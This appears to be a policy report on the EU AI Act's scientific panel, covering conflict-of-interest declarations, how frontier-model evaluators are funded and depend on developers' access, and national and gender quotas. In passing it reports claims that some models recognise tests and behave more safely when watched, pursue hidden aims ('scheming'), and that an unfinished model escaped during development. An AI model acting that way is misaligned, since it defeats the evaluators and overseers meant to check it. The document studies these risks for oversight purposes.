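The regulation also does not require anyone to publish the results of the screening. The public can see that a member declared shares in a developer, but not whether the AI Office considered the shares a conflict or restricted her work. It cannot see the declarations of rejected candidates either. This makes it very hard to judge how strict the screening was.

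### Relying on candidates' honesty

The form works only if candidates answer it fully, because the AI Office has to rely partly on what they report. It can find a scientist's publications and often her past employers, but it cannot easily discover her private investments or consulting work that was never made public.

The dental case shows how this can fail without any dishonesty. Another member of the working group did not declare two clinical studies he had carried out for a company with a stake in the subject, because he thought he did not need to (FDAnews, *EC Properly Handled SCENIHR Conflict of Interest Issue, Ombudsman Says*). The committee's secretariat decided that he should have declared the studies but that they did not create a conflict, and the Ombudsman agreed. The complainant said that he had told the secretariat about the company's funding, and that it contacted the expert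 only for that reason.

If the complainant is right, an outsider caught something the screening missed. This is a strong argument for publishing the declarations, and a reason to make them easy to find.

### An institution that checks its own choices

The AI Office screens the candidates and then relies on the advice of those it selects. It had to fill 60 seats with specialists who are hard to find, and each rejection made that harder. This gives it a reason to treat a candidate's problematic interests as manageable. It also has a reason to be strict, because ICCL warned that providers could go to court over decisions based on a biased panel's advice.

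There are practical arguments for this arrangement. The AI Office knows which tasks are coming up, so it can judge whether an interest such as a patent on watermarking is likely to matter. An outside reviewer would need time to learn this and would also have to see candidates' private information. The Act also makes the AI Office responsible for managing conflicts of interest.

More seriously, nobody outside the Commission can check the result of the screening. In the dental case, the Commission at first described only its general method to the complainant, citing the experts' privacy. After the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, the Commission explained its assessments of the six members the complainant had named.

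The Commission has taken a similar position on another AI appointment. In June 2026 it made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, its special envoy for industrial AI. He agreed to suspend his roles on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, and the Commission said it had safeguards in place (Agence Europe, *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place*, 2026). Members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish his declaration and the full conflict assessment (Euronews, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*, 2026). In August the Commission said it could not release documents from the assessment for privacy reasons (Borak, *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*, 2026). The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into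 Commission AI envoy appointment*, 2026).

Different rules apply to special advisers, and the panel's members do have to publish their declarations. But the Commission could make the same privacy argument if asked how it had assessed a panel member. It could meet most of the concern by publishing one or two sentences on each conflict it found and the restrictions it imposed. The declared interest would already be public, so this would reveal little more about the expert's private life.

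### Share options and charitable funders

Options matter because they can be worth a lot to someone who has invested nothing. Suppose an expert can buy 1,000 shares at €10 each and they now trade at €50. She could make €40,000, but she may reasonably say she has no "current investment" in the company. The form does not explain how to value options, or shares in a private company with no market price. The ban on contracts probably covers many option agreements, which makes the gap less serious, but the AI Office can apply the ban only if it knows the options exist. Adding "including options" to question 4 would fix most of these problems.

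Charitable funders are a harder case. A foundation that pays for AI safety research may also own part of an AI company, or depend on a donor who does. If that foundation is an evaluator's main source of income, an outsider could reasonably wonder whether the evaluator would publish a result that cost the foundation a great deal of money, even if the evaluator's staff never think about the connection when they test the company's models.

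The Commission had some reason not to ask about funders' investments. Many universities and pension funds own shares in technology companies, and experts cannot be expected to trace the investments of every organisation that has supported them. Experts do name their funders on the form, so readers can look up any holdings the funders publish. It would be more practical to ask experts only about funders that provide a large part of their salary or their employer's budget, and whether they know of any stake those funders hold in an AI developer.

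## Where the skill to evaluate frontier models sits and who pays for it

The panel would lose little expertise under strict independence rules if many experts could test frontier models without relying on the companies that build them. In its September 2024 letter, ICCL told the Commission that an excellent and impartial panel would not be hard to find, because the EU and its member states already fund the best academics in their fields. But the letter also quoted Jonathan Kanter, then a senior US competition official, who found it "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert" in many areas. Both claims can be true only if Europe's AI researchers are unusually free of industry ties, and ICCL gave no evidence that they are.

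Recent data suggest that AI developers' biggest advantage is their control over access to models and inside information. They probably also employ most of the people with the skills to evaluate frontier models, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### What an evaluation requires

To test whether a model can break into a company's network, engineers build a practice network, connect the model to hacking tools and let it try many times. They then read the records of its attempts to check whether any failures came from a broken tool rather than a lack of ability. This work requires access to the model, computing power to run it, engineers who can build and interpret the tests, and some knowledge of how the developer trained it.

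An evaluator that can't afford enough computing power could wrongly conclude that a model is safe. A model that fails to break into a computer system on a budget of $100 might succeed on $10,000. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warned that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

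Through an API, an evaluator sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outside evaluators also need "white-box" access, which lets them inspect a model's internal workings. Some models, it says, can distinguish a test from real use and may behave more safely during the test, which could mislead an evaluator who sees only their outputs.

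Knowing how a model was trained helps evaluators interpret its test results. If a developer trained its model on problems very similar to those in a test, a high score is weak evidence of how well the model would handle new problems.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access and information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how providers can comply with the Act, calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice.

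### What only developers have

Outsiders can rent computing power and hire engineers, but they can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. Apollo Research warns that companies may deploy such models internally before anyone has fully assessed them, possibly letting them change code and use company systems.

Developers also keep most details of training to themselves. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The developers of several of the most resource-intensive models to build, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did not disclose the model's size, the amount of training data or the length of training.

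Most outside evaluators have not seen developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). From outside, they can test whether a model refuses to help a hacker, but not whether the company's staff ignore alarms from its monitoring software.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all voluntarily took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside their own companies, according to METR's *Why donate?*. METR is a US non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced systems.

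The Hugging Face incident shows why internal access matters. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo earns money from evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is strong because testing the final version comes too late if an unfinished one has already escaped.

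The Commission no longer has to rely entirely on companies' goodwill for access to their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation on model evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August 2026 and covers the technical means by which providers must give access. This helps with evaluations that the Commission orders, but it doesn't help a university researcher who wants to test an unreleased model for her own work.

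Developers' staff are not necessarily the best evaluators. Apollo Research argues that understanding how "scheming" (a model's pursuit of hidden aims) emerges probably takes different expertise from building models. Detecting it is also not central to developers' products, so they have less commercial reason to hire for it. An outside organisation can gather the specialists in one place and spread their work across several developers. Apollo is describing its own business here too, but the distinction between building and testing seems right, since an engineer who excels at speeding up training may not know how to find out whether a model is hiding something.

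### How much of the field is in industry

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, universities built one, and companies and universities built five together, according to Stanford HAI. The figures are based on a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or are highly cited. The list is not exhaustive, and it doesn't show who has the skill to test models.

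Companies also own most of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It adds up the chips each company has acquired and converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. For Nvidia chips, which make up most of the total, it relies on Nvidia's earnings commentary, analysts' estimates and customers' capital spending.

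But the owners rent out much of this computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a more tentative estimate that five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An evaluator with enough money can therefore rent chips, which helps if the developer has published the model's weights. Otherwise, the model runs on computers the developer controls or has approved, and the evaluator needs permission and usage credit instead.

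*Attention and Money Is All You Need* linked the publication records of 42,000 AI researchers to employment data from the US Census Bureau and found that 68% of them worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found a similar shift towards top technology firms between 2005 and 2020 in data on 150,000 computer scientists. Both datasets end before ChatGPT appeared, and neither study counts evaluators separately.

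Publication counts suggest that AI skill sits mainly in academia, but they understate what companies know. Academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI, which left out papers whose authors had no known affiliation. Industry's contributions to the year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024, but this doesn't necessarily mean that companies' researchers have become less skilled. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* found that researchers who moved to industry published less and patented more.

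*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its test results. Of the 519 evaluations the researchers traced, 68% were internal. Outside organisations did the other 166 or so, and often the same few worked with several developers. Developers decide what goes into a system card, so the 68% figure partly reflects what they chose to mention.

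*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which draws partly on its authors' own experience, also describes the outside field as a small number of specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies. Most frontier testing therefore appears to happen inside developers, although these outside groups can do it too.

### How four evaluators pay for their work

METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It now also turns down donations from frontier companies' employees. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

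METR accepts large amounts of free model use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided access and "tokens", the units in which developers measure and charge for use. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would affect much of its work. A small part of its income comes from the AI Office, which pays it for technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks.

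Under its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it.

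In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. It has raised money from investors and is building software that monitors AI coding agents. Apollo says it wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It could therefore end up evaluating a developer that also buys its software. Apollo has reserved one board seat, and a second once the board grows, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. These seats give Apollo some protection from investor pressure, but less from customer pressure.

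Under the policy in *We are committed to transparency*, the US research non-profit FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, so that charitable money doesn't subsidise them, but caps their combined share at 10% of its total annual revenue. Most of its money comes from elsewhere, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced commitments from a range of funders.

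FAR.AI keeps the right to publish findings that contain no confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. But it may sign non-disclosure agreements, so it often cannot comment on its tests of unreleased models. It promises never to sign anything that would limit what it can say about publicly available models.

The UK's AI Security Institute runs mainly on public money. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Its description of these resources doesn't mention fees from developers. The institute tests leading models before release and describes its access to companies' development methods as "privileged".

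The institute does take industry money for its research grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to its Alignment Project, a fund of about £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the project. The money goes to outside researchers and doesn't pay for the institute's model testing, but OpenAI is supplying about a fifth of a fund run by a body that tests its models.

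It isn't obvious whether METR or Apollo is more independent. An evaluator that charges developers could lose business after a harsh report. One that works for free avoids that risk, but it must keep its donors happy, and it saves developers the cost of the work. FAR.AI caps each developer's share of its income at a tenth, which is a sensible compromise. A company like Apollo would find such a cap hard to adopt, since evaluating developers' models is a large part of its work.

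### Six ways to depend on a developer

These arrangements, and those of individual experts, involve six kinds of dependence.

| Channel | What the expert could lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Her income | Developers' own staff, who run most evaluations in system cards |
| Contract | Fees and repeat business | Apollo Research charging the companies it tests |
| Grant | Money for research | A university laboratory with company funding |
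| Shares | Part of her savings | A former employee who keeps her shares |
| Access | The ability to do her work | METR's free tokens |
| Career prospects | A future job | An evaluator who hopes to join a developer |

The panel's ban on jobs and contracts deals best with salaries, which are also the easiest tie to find. It deals less well with contracts, because it does not cover those that only an expert's employer holds. Epoch AI, the source of much of the data on industry's dominance, evaluated models for xAI in 2025 and ran a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024, according to its *Support us*.

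Access may be the most important channel of industry influence over evaluators, because money cannot fully replace it. Evaluators who lose a donor can find another, but only the developer can give them early access to its next model. The developer doesn't need to threaten to withdraw access, since evaluators know that it is voluntary and that other organisations would like to have it.

Developers have reasons to keep granting evaluators access. Cutting off a well-known critic would look bad, and some laws now require outside checks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an Illinois law, SB 315, under which large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. Laws like this make evaluators harder to avoid, but a developer that can choose its auditor can still pick one it expects to be lenient.

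Career prospects are the hardest channel to regulate, because an expert's hopes of a job in industry leave no record. The top 1% of industry scientists who publish earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. Barnes has said that developers' rising pay makes it harder for METR to recruit. A young evaluator may therefore have a good reason to stay on friendly terms with a company that could multiply her salary, even if she has never applied for a job there.

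Shares are easier to deal with because their owner can usually sell them. Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, sold all her shares in the company to reduce real or perceived conflicts with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she also signed an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company, although she later received legal advice that the promise was unlikely to be enforceable. Selling shares does not cancel such an agreement, so a form that covers only current investments would not reveal it.

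### Charitable funders with a stake in AI companies

Some donors to AI safety charities have invested in AI companies. In 2021 Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first large funding round, and that Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt had also invested.

All three men also support AI safety research. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which recommended a $2,178,700 grant to Apollo, according to its *Apollo Research General Support*. METR says its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt founded with his wife, and donors acting on recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances.

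These investments do not show that any funder has asked for a gentler evaluation of Anthropic. The donors may have backed both Anthropic and outside evaluators because they worry about AI risks. A donor who plans to give his shares away has less personal interest in their price, though a higher price would still give his foundation more to spend.

An expert's financial link to the industry can also run through several funders. According to *FAR.AI Grant Program*, FAR.AI makes grants to academics, including researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Barbara campuses, with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. If a professor with one of these grants joined the panel, she might name only FAR.AI on her declaration. A reader would have to trace the money from FAR.AI to Open Philanthropy and then to Moskovitz, and find out what he had invested in, which very few people would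 do for 60 experts.

Evaluators cannot easily avoid such funders because there are few to choose from. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurs among the funders of evaluations in system cards, and that funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. It also found that developers fund some of the evaluators that test their models. The study covers only disclosed funding.

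### Company money in universities

Universities are the obvious place to find experts without industry jobs, but many academics take company money. ICCL based its warning about this partly on *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' support for academic research with the tobacco industry's. They looked up the funding of AI researchers on the permanent or tenure-track faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

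This result is striking, but it predates ChatGPT and does not cover European universities, which supply many of the EU's experts. The four universities are among those that companies most want to work with, so the share elsewhere could be much lower. Academics whose funding the study could not trace may also differ from the rest. Knowing that a professor received company money is also not enough to tell how much she depends on it.

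More recent employment studies suggest that the best-known AI academics keep moving to companies. If so, the experts who remain in universities may have former colleagues and students throughout the industry. These personal ties would not show up in a count of grants.

### Whether money changes the findings

*The Grey Hoodie Project* and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* both trace where money goes, but neither shows that funding changes what evaluators find. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare the results of evaluators who do the same work but are funded differently.

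The best way to test whether developers' fees make evaluators lenient would be to give the same model, access and budget to several evaluators that a developer pays and several that it does not. That would be difficult because the field is small and organisations specialise in different risks. Comparing published reports would be easier but could mislead. If paid evaluators reported fewer problems, the fees might have made them lenient, or developers might have hired evaluators who were already lenient. Non-disclosure agreements would also keep some of the worst results out of the comparison.

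Money could also affect an evaluation without making any number in the report wrong. An evaluator might test for the risks a developer is comfortable discussing, or describe an alarming result in mild language. Either would give readers too favourable a view of the model.

The case for strict rules therefore rests mainly on incentives and on what has happened in other industries. These are reasonable grounds for caution, just as a judge is barred from a case about her own company without proof that she took a bribe. But they do not justify assuming that every evaluator with a developer as a client is biased.

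### How the AI Office wants to judge evaluators

The AI Office is developing a system to score the qualifications and independence of the outside organisations that providers bring in to test models with systemic risk. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the discussion in October. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) says that the workshop was not intended to cover the independence rules for the scientific panel or for experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model.

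The European Commission wants evaluators to know the field they are testing, such as cybersecurity, and to have the skills to assess systemic risks. They should also be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". This is broader than the panel's ban, since managerial influence would cover, for example, a provider that can appoint an evaluator's directors, and operational influence could cover one that decides which tests to run.

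Financial influence is hard to avoid because providers normally pay the evaluators they hire. A ban on all payment would rule out Apollo's way of working and leave the job to evaluators funded by donors or public money. A score could instead give more points to an evaluator that gets 5% of its income from the provider than to one that gets 60%, and it could also count free tokens. Workshop participants suggested ways to clarify the scoring system and its criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

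Experts from 19 organisations took part. The Office chose them for their experience of high-quality evaluations and their work on how to govern them. Many probably work for organisations that the system would later score, which would give them a reason to prefer criteria their employers already meet. This matters less than it would on the panel, because the participants only commented on a proposal and the Office can ignore their comments.

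### Frontier evaluation without company money

The UK institute is the best evidence that a public body can do this work. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute was the only government body outside the US to get access for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement. Security experts cited the findings widely.

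Public money does not guarantee access to models. In the same episode, Anthropic chose who could test Mythos, and the EU's AI Office was not among them. The AI Security Institute's skill also comes partly from industry. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to the institute. A rule barring everyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude some of the people who made the institute effective.

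The Commission has some skill in evaluating models itself. In July 2025 the AI Office was one of three members of an international network of AI safety institutes that ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). In February 2026 staff from the Office and the Joint Research Centre published a paper in *Science* on how to get useful information from evaluations without overburdening providers (European Commission, *New paper in Science*, 2026). However, running tests in a joint exercise is easier than investigating a developer that does not want to cooperate.

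University researchers can also build this skill on models that some developers let anyone download. According to Stanford HAI, unrestricted release of weights was the second most common way to release notable models in 2025, after access through an API. In May 2026, Epoch AI described open models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". Academics can study the internals of such models, retrain them and publish whatever they find without asking the developer. They would learn most of the methods the panel needs without depending on any company, but would still have to rely on others for information about what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

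## Selecting for expertise, nationality and gender

Article 68(2) of the AI Act required the Commission to ensure "fair gender and geographical representation" on the panel, as well as expertise and independence (artificialintelligenceact.eu). To meet this requirement, the implementing regulation sets nationality quotas and uses gender as a tie-break. These rules affect the panel's independence because they change whom the Commission can choose, and few people can evaluate frontier models without depending on a developer.

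### Eight areas of expertise

The Act requires "scientific or technical expertise" in AI. The Commission's 2024 draft of the implementing regulation also included expertise in applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality. The AAE, which represents European actuaries, pointed out that this was broader than the Act but supported it (AAE, 2024). The final regulation adds "sociotechnical" expertise (on how technology and society affect each other) and expertise on the impacts of AI.

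The European Commission's 2025 call narrowed the search again, this time to experts on general-purpose models, because the rules on those models were about to take effect. It listed eight areas of expertise, and a candidate needs only one of them. The last column below is an interpretation and is not part of the call.

| Area | Examples from the call | Who might qualify without having worked on frontier models |
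|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of models | Benchmarks, red-teaming, forecasting, fundamental rights assessments, economic analysis | Economists and human rights lawyers who study AI |
| Risk assessment methods | Risk modelling, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) | Safety engineers who have moved into AI |
| Technical mitigations | Safety fine-tuning, filters, watermarking, incident response | Watermarking specialists |
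| Misuse and deployment risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, manipulation, discrimination, loss of control | Biosecurity experts, scholars of discrimination |
| Cyber offence | Finding and exploiting software flaws, attacks on critical infrastructure | Security researchers |
| Providers' own security | Theft or leaks of model weights, models copying themselves out | Information security specialists |
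| Emergent risks | Deceptive behaviour, self-replication, recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) | Very few people, mostly those who study open models |
| Computing power | Measuring the computing power used in training, checking providers' claims about it | Specialists in large-scale computing |

Six of the eight headings name general-purpose models. Of the other two, cyber offence mentions these models in the call's description, and computing power helps determine which of them fall into the systemic-risk class. The list is therefore closely tied to the models, but much less to the companies that build them. A biologist who studies whether chatbots help people make pathogens could qualify without having visited a developer. Securing model weights and investigating deceptive behaviour are harder to learn from outside, because companies keep the most advanced systems, and the records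 of what has gone wrong with them, mostly in-house.

The call sets no minimum number of experts for each area. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) had suggested "proportionate representation" across fields, with enough technical depth to evaluate advanced models. The European Commission says that the members' expertise covers all eight areas, but does not say how many members work in each.

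Those numbers affect whether the panel can replace a member who has a conflict of interest. If only three members can check a provider's claims about computing power, and one of them owns shares in that provider, the panel can't fill the roles of rapporteur and two contributors with independent specialists. With ten such members, it could easily replace her. According to the European Commission, the panel began planning its first work in November 2026, on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and sociotechnical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The call includes all of these fields, so the panel should have at least one member for each.

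### A PhD and "proven scientific impact"

Candidates also needed a relevant PhD or comparable experience, as well as a professional background and "proven scientific impact" in research on AI or its effects. The call doesn't define impact, but publications and citations are the obvious evidence, which gives academics an advantage over company researchers, who tend to publish less.

This criterion probably made the panel less dependent on industry, although that wasn't its stated purpose. But it may also have hurt some independent evaluators' chances of selection. Someone who has spent three years testing unreleased models under non-disclosure agreements may have the right skills but very little evidence of them that she can show the Commission.

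Candidates could attach a statement confirming their expertise from a public authority in an EU member state, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. This could help someone whose work for a government is confidential. It also lets national governments promote their favourites. Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who criticised the quotas in October 2025, urged the Commission not to "blindly trust" member states' recommendations.

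Zenner also wanted members in their 20s and 30s who are working on frontier AI. Equivalent experience can substitute for the required PhD, but a record of scientific impact takes time to build.

### The nationality arithmetic

Under Article 3(4) of the implementing regulation, each of the 27 EU member states and three EEA EFTA states should have at least one national on the panel and no more than three. Together, nationals of these states must make up at least four-fifths of the members.

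On a panel of 60, four-fifths is 48 seats, which leaves at most 12 for everyone else. If each of the 30 countries has a qualified candidate, 30 of the 48 seats go to one national from each, and the other 18 go to second or third nationals of the same countries.

The table compares these limits with a count of the Commission's list of members, as updated on 5 November 2026.

| | Limit on a panel of 60 | Members on the list |
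|---|---|---|
| EU and EEA EFTA nationals | At least 48 | 49 |
| Other nationals | At most 12 | 11 |
| EU and EEA EFTA countries with a member | 30, subject to exceptions | 29 |
| Most members from any one of these countries | 3 | 3 |

The 49 are 47 EU nationals, one Icelander and one Norwegian. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three members each. Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania have two each, and the other 14 member states have one each. Among the other nationals, Canada, the UK and the US have two members each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each.

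The list of members includes nobody from Liechtenstein, although an overview published by artificialintelligenceact.eu in July 2026 says that every EU and EEA EFTA country has at least one member. The most likely explanation is that nobody qualified applied, since the country has only about 40,000 people.

### When the Commission can depart from the quotas

The regulation allows for a case like Liechtenstein's because the one-to-three rule applies only if a country has applicants who meet the call's criteria and the Commission can still cover the relevant areas of expertise well enough. The four-fifths share has no such exceptions.

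It is less clear whether the Commission could appoint a fourth person from one country if expertise were in short supply. The exception for expertise in Article 3(4) seems to apply to the maximum as well as the minimum, but recital 4 of the European Commission's regulation says that there should be no more than three "in any event". The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, part of an international society of computing professionals, had warned in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) that some expertise in high demand may exist only in certain regions. It suggested that expertise might need to take precedence over the limit. The Commission stayed within the limit for every country, so the question hasn't come up in practice.

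The regulation's maximum per country doesn't cover countries outside the EU and EEA EFTA, so under the regulation all 12 of the remaining seats could go to Americans. However, the Commission's page describes a maximum of three from "each country", and no outside country has more than two.

The Commission also made the quotas easier to meet by choosing a panel of 60, the largest the regulation allows. It sets the number of seats for each term after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. The one-per-country rule could take up 30 seats, which is half of a panel of 60 but three-quarters of a panel of 40.

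### Nationality and place of work

The rule is based on experts' nationality, regardless of where they work. An Estonian who tests models for an evaluator in London or California fills a European seat, while a Brazilian who has taught in Paris for 20 years doesn't. The regulation doesn't specify how to count someone with two nationalities.

The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced* names three of the centre's staff as panel members: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo. The Commission lists them as Irish, Italian and Spanish, so they count towards the 48 seats even though their centre is in the UK. Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and is its only Irish member.

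The reverse happens in Germany. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin. The Commission lists them as Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese, so they fill three of the 12 seats for other nationals. Luxembourg's only member, the law scholar Michèle Finck, belongs to a research group at the University of Tübingen, also in Germany.

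Counting nationality makes the quotas much less restrictive. The Commission can recruit from the places where experts who evaluate frontier models are concentrated, as long as it picks Europeans who work there. But the quotas therefore do little to keep the panel away from the industry's main centres. A European who moved to San Francisco to work on frontier models may have more former colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic than most American academics do.

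### The gender tie-break

The Commission must ensure gender balance "to the extent possible". If two candidates are equally qualified, it must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. This rule doesn't apply if one candidate is even slightly better qualified.

The gender rule is much weaker than the nationality rule because it sets no minimum number of women or men. How often it affects selection depends on what the Commission means by "equally qualified". Experts in different fields, such as biological weapons and computing power, are hard to rank against each other, so officials could treat many such pairs as equally qualified, or almost none.

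The Commission says on its page about the panel that it followed this preference, but it doesn't give the number of men and women among members or applicants. Without the figures for applicants, a count of members wouldn't show whether the tie-break had any effect. For example, a panel that is 40% women would probably reflect an effort by the Commission if 20% of applicants were women, but would only reflect who applied if 40% were.

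### Zenner's case against the quotas

Zenner argues that member states "drastically restricted" the Commission's choice of experts. Advanced AI is a young field, and he doubts that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus each have an expert who is fully prepared for this work. He wanted the Commission to use the exception for expertise, and ideally choose world-renowned researchers instead of following national quotas. He says earlier European expert groups had only AI generalists, who were often close to public policy discussions but far from the technology.

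His one factual mistake is to count Switzerland among the countries whose nationals fill the 48 reserved seats. EFTA countries count only if they are also in the European Economic Area, and Switzerland isn't. The panel's Swiss member, Vincent Lenders, therefore holds one of the 12 other seats. The mistake is easy to make, because the European Commission's announcement of the call referred loosely to "EU or EFTA Member States". The Future of Life Institute probably made it too, since it calculated that one expert per country would leave 29 of the 60 seats, which implies 31 countries instead of 30.

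Member states may well have pressed for the quotas, as Zenner says, but the limit of three per member state was already in the draft that the ACM committee commented on in November 2024, four months before the Commission adopted the regulation. Any pressure for that limit must have come before the Commission published the draft. The Act also required fair geographical representation, so the Commission would have needed some rule on nationality even if no government had asked for one.

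Zenner is right that the minimum can put a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one. A country's only applicant has to meet the criteria, for which one area of expertise is enough, but doesn't have to be among the best 60 candidates. This should do little damage to individual tasks, because the Commission assigns work according to expertise and can leave members out of tasks they don't understand.

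Voting is a bigger problem because a qualified alert needs the support of a majority of all members, or 31 out of 60, which gives an abstention the same effect as a vote against. If 16 members abstained because an alert was too technical for them, 31 of the other 44, or about 70%, would have to support it. A panel with many non-specialists could find it harder to warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, even if none of them had any tie to the company that developed it.

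### The case for quotas

One argument for quotas is that they give the panel legitimacy. Its advice can lead to fines and product withdrawals across the EU, and governments may accept it more readily if no small group of countries dominates the panel. The Future of Life Institute supported the minimum for this reason. It also favoured combining a European majority with some seats for outsiders, because expertise on AI risks is scarce everywhere. The 11 members from other countries are too few to pass an alert by themselves or to reach the 20 members needed to support a request for a company's documents.

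Quotas might also help national enforcement. Recital 9 describes the panel's support for market surveillance authorities as a way to reinforce national capacities. A Latvian regulator may find it easier to work with an expert who speaks Latvian and knows the country's institutions. But members don't have to live in their home country and don't represent it, which weakens this argument.

The third argument is that quotas make the Commission search more widely. Without them, officials might have relied on the few universities and evaluators they already knew. Europe has established networks of AI researchers to draw on, and one of them, ELLIS (2026), counts ten of its affiliates among the 60 members. A minimum for each country pushes officials to look beyond the best-connected institutions, and could turn up good people whom developers haven't yet hired or funded.

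### Quotas and the supply of independent experts

The one-per-country minimum probably had a modest effect. It could only have mattered in countries with exactly one member, because the Commission chose more than the minimum elsewhere. Fourteen member states, Iceland and Norway have one member each, so at most 16 people owe their seats to the rule. The number is probably lower, because some of them would have been chosen anyway. Ó hÉigeartaigh is an obvious example, since the other members put him forward as chair.

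The limit of three may have excluded more people. Seven countries reached it, including the EU's five most populous. These countries have many universities, so the Commission may have turned down German or French academics with no industry ties because three of their compatriots already had seats. The four-fifths share seems to have mattered less, since the Commission left one of the 12 seats for other nationals unused, though it may have kept that seat in reserve so that it could replace a European member more easily later.

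The quotas could have both raised and lowered the panel's independence. The minimum may have brought in experts from countries with no frontier developer, who are perhaps less likely to have worked for one. The limit of three may have kept out independent academics from larger countries. The four-fifths share restricts the number of Americans, which probably excludes both people with close ties to the leading companies and some of the most experienced independent evaluators. The quotas seem more likely to have slightly reduced the panel's technical depth than to have changed its independence much, but this is a guess about people whose names aren't public.

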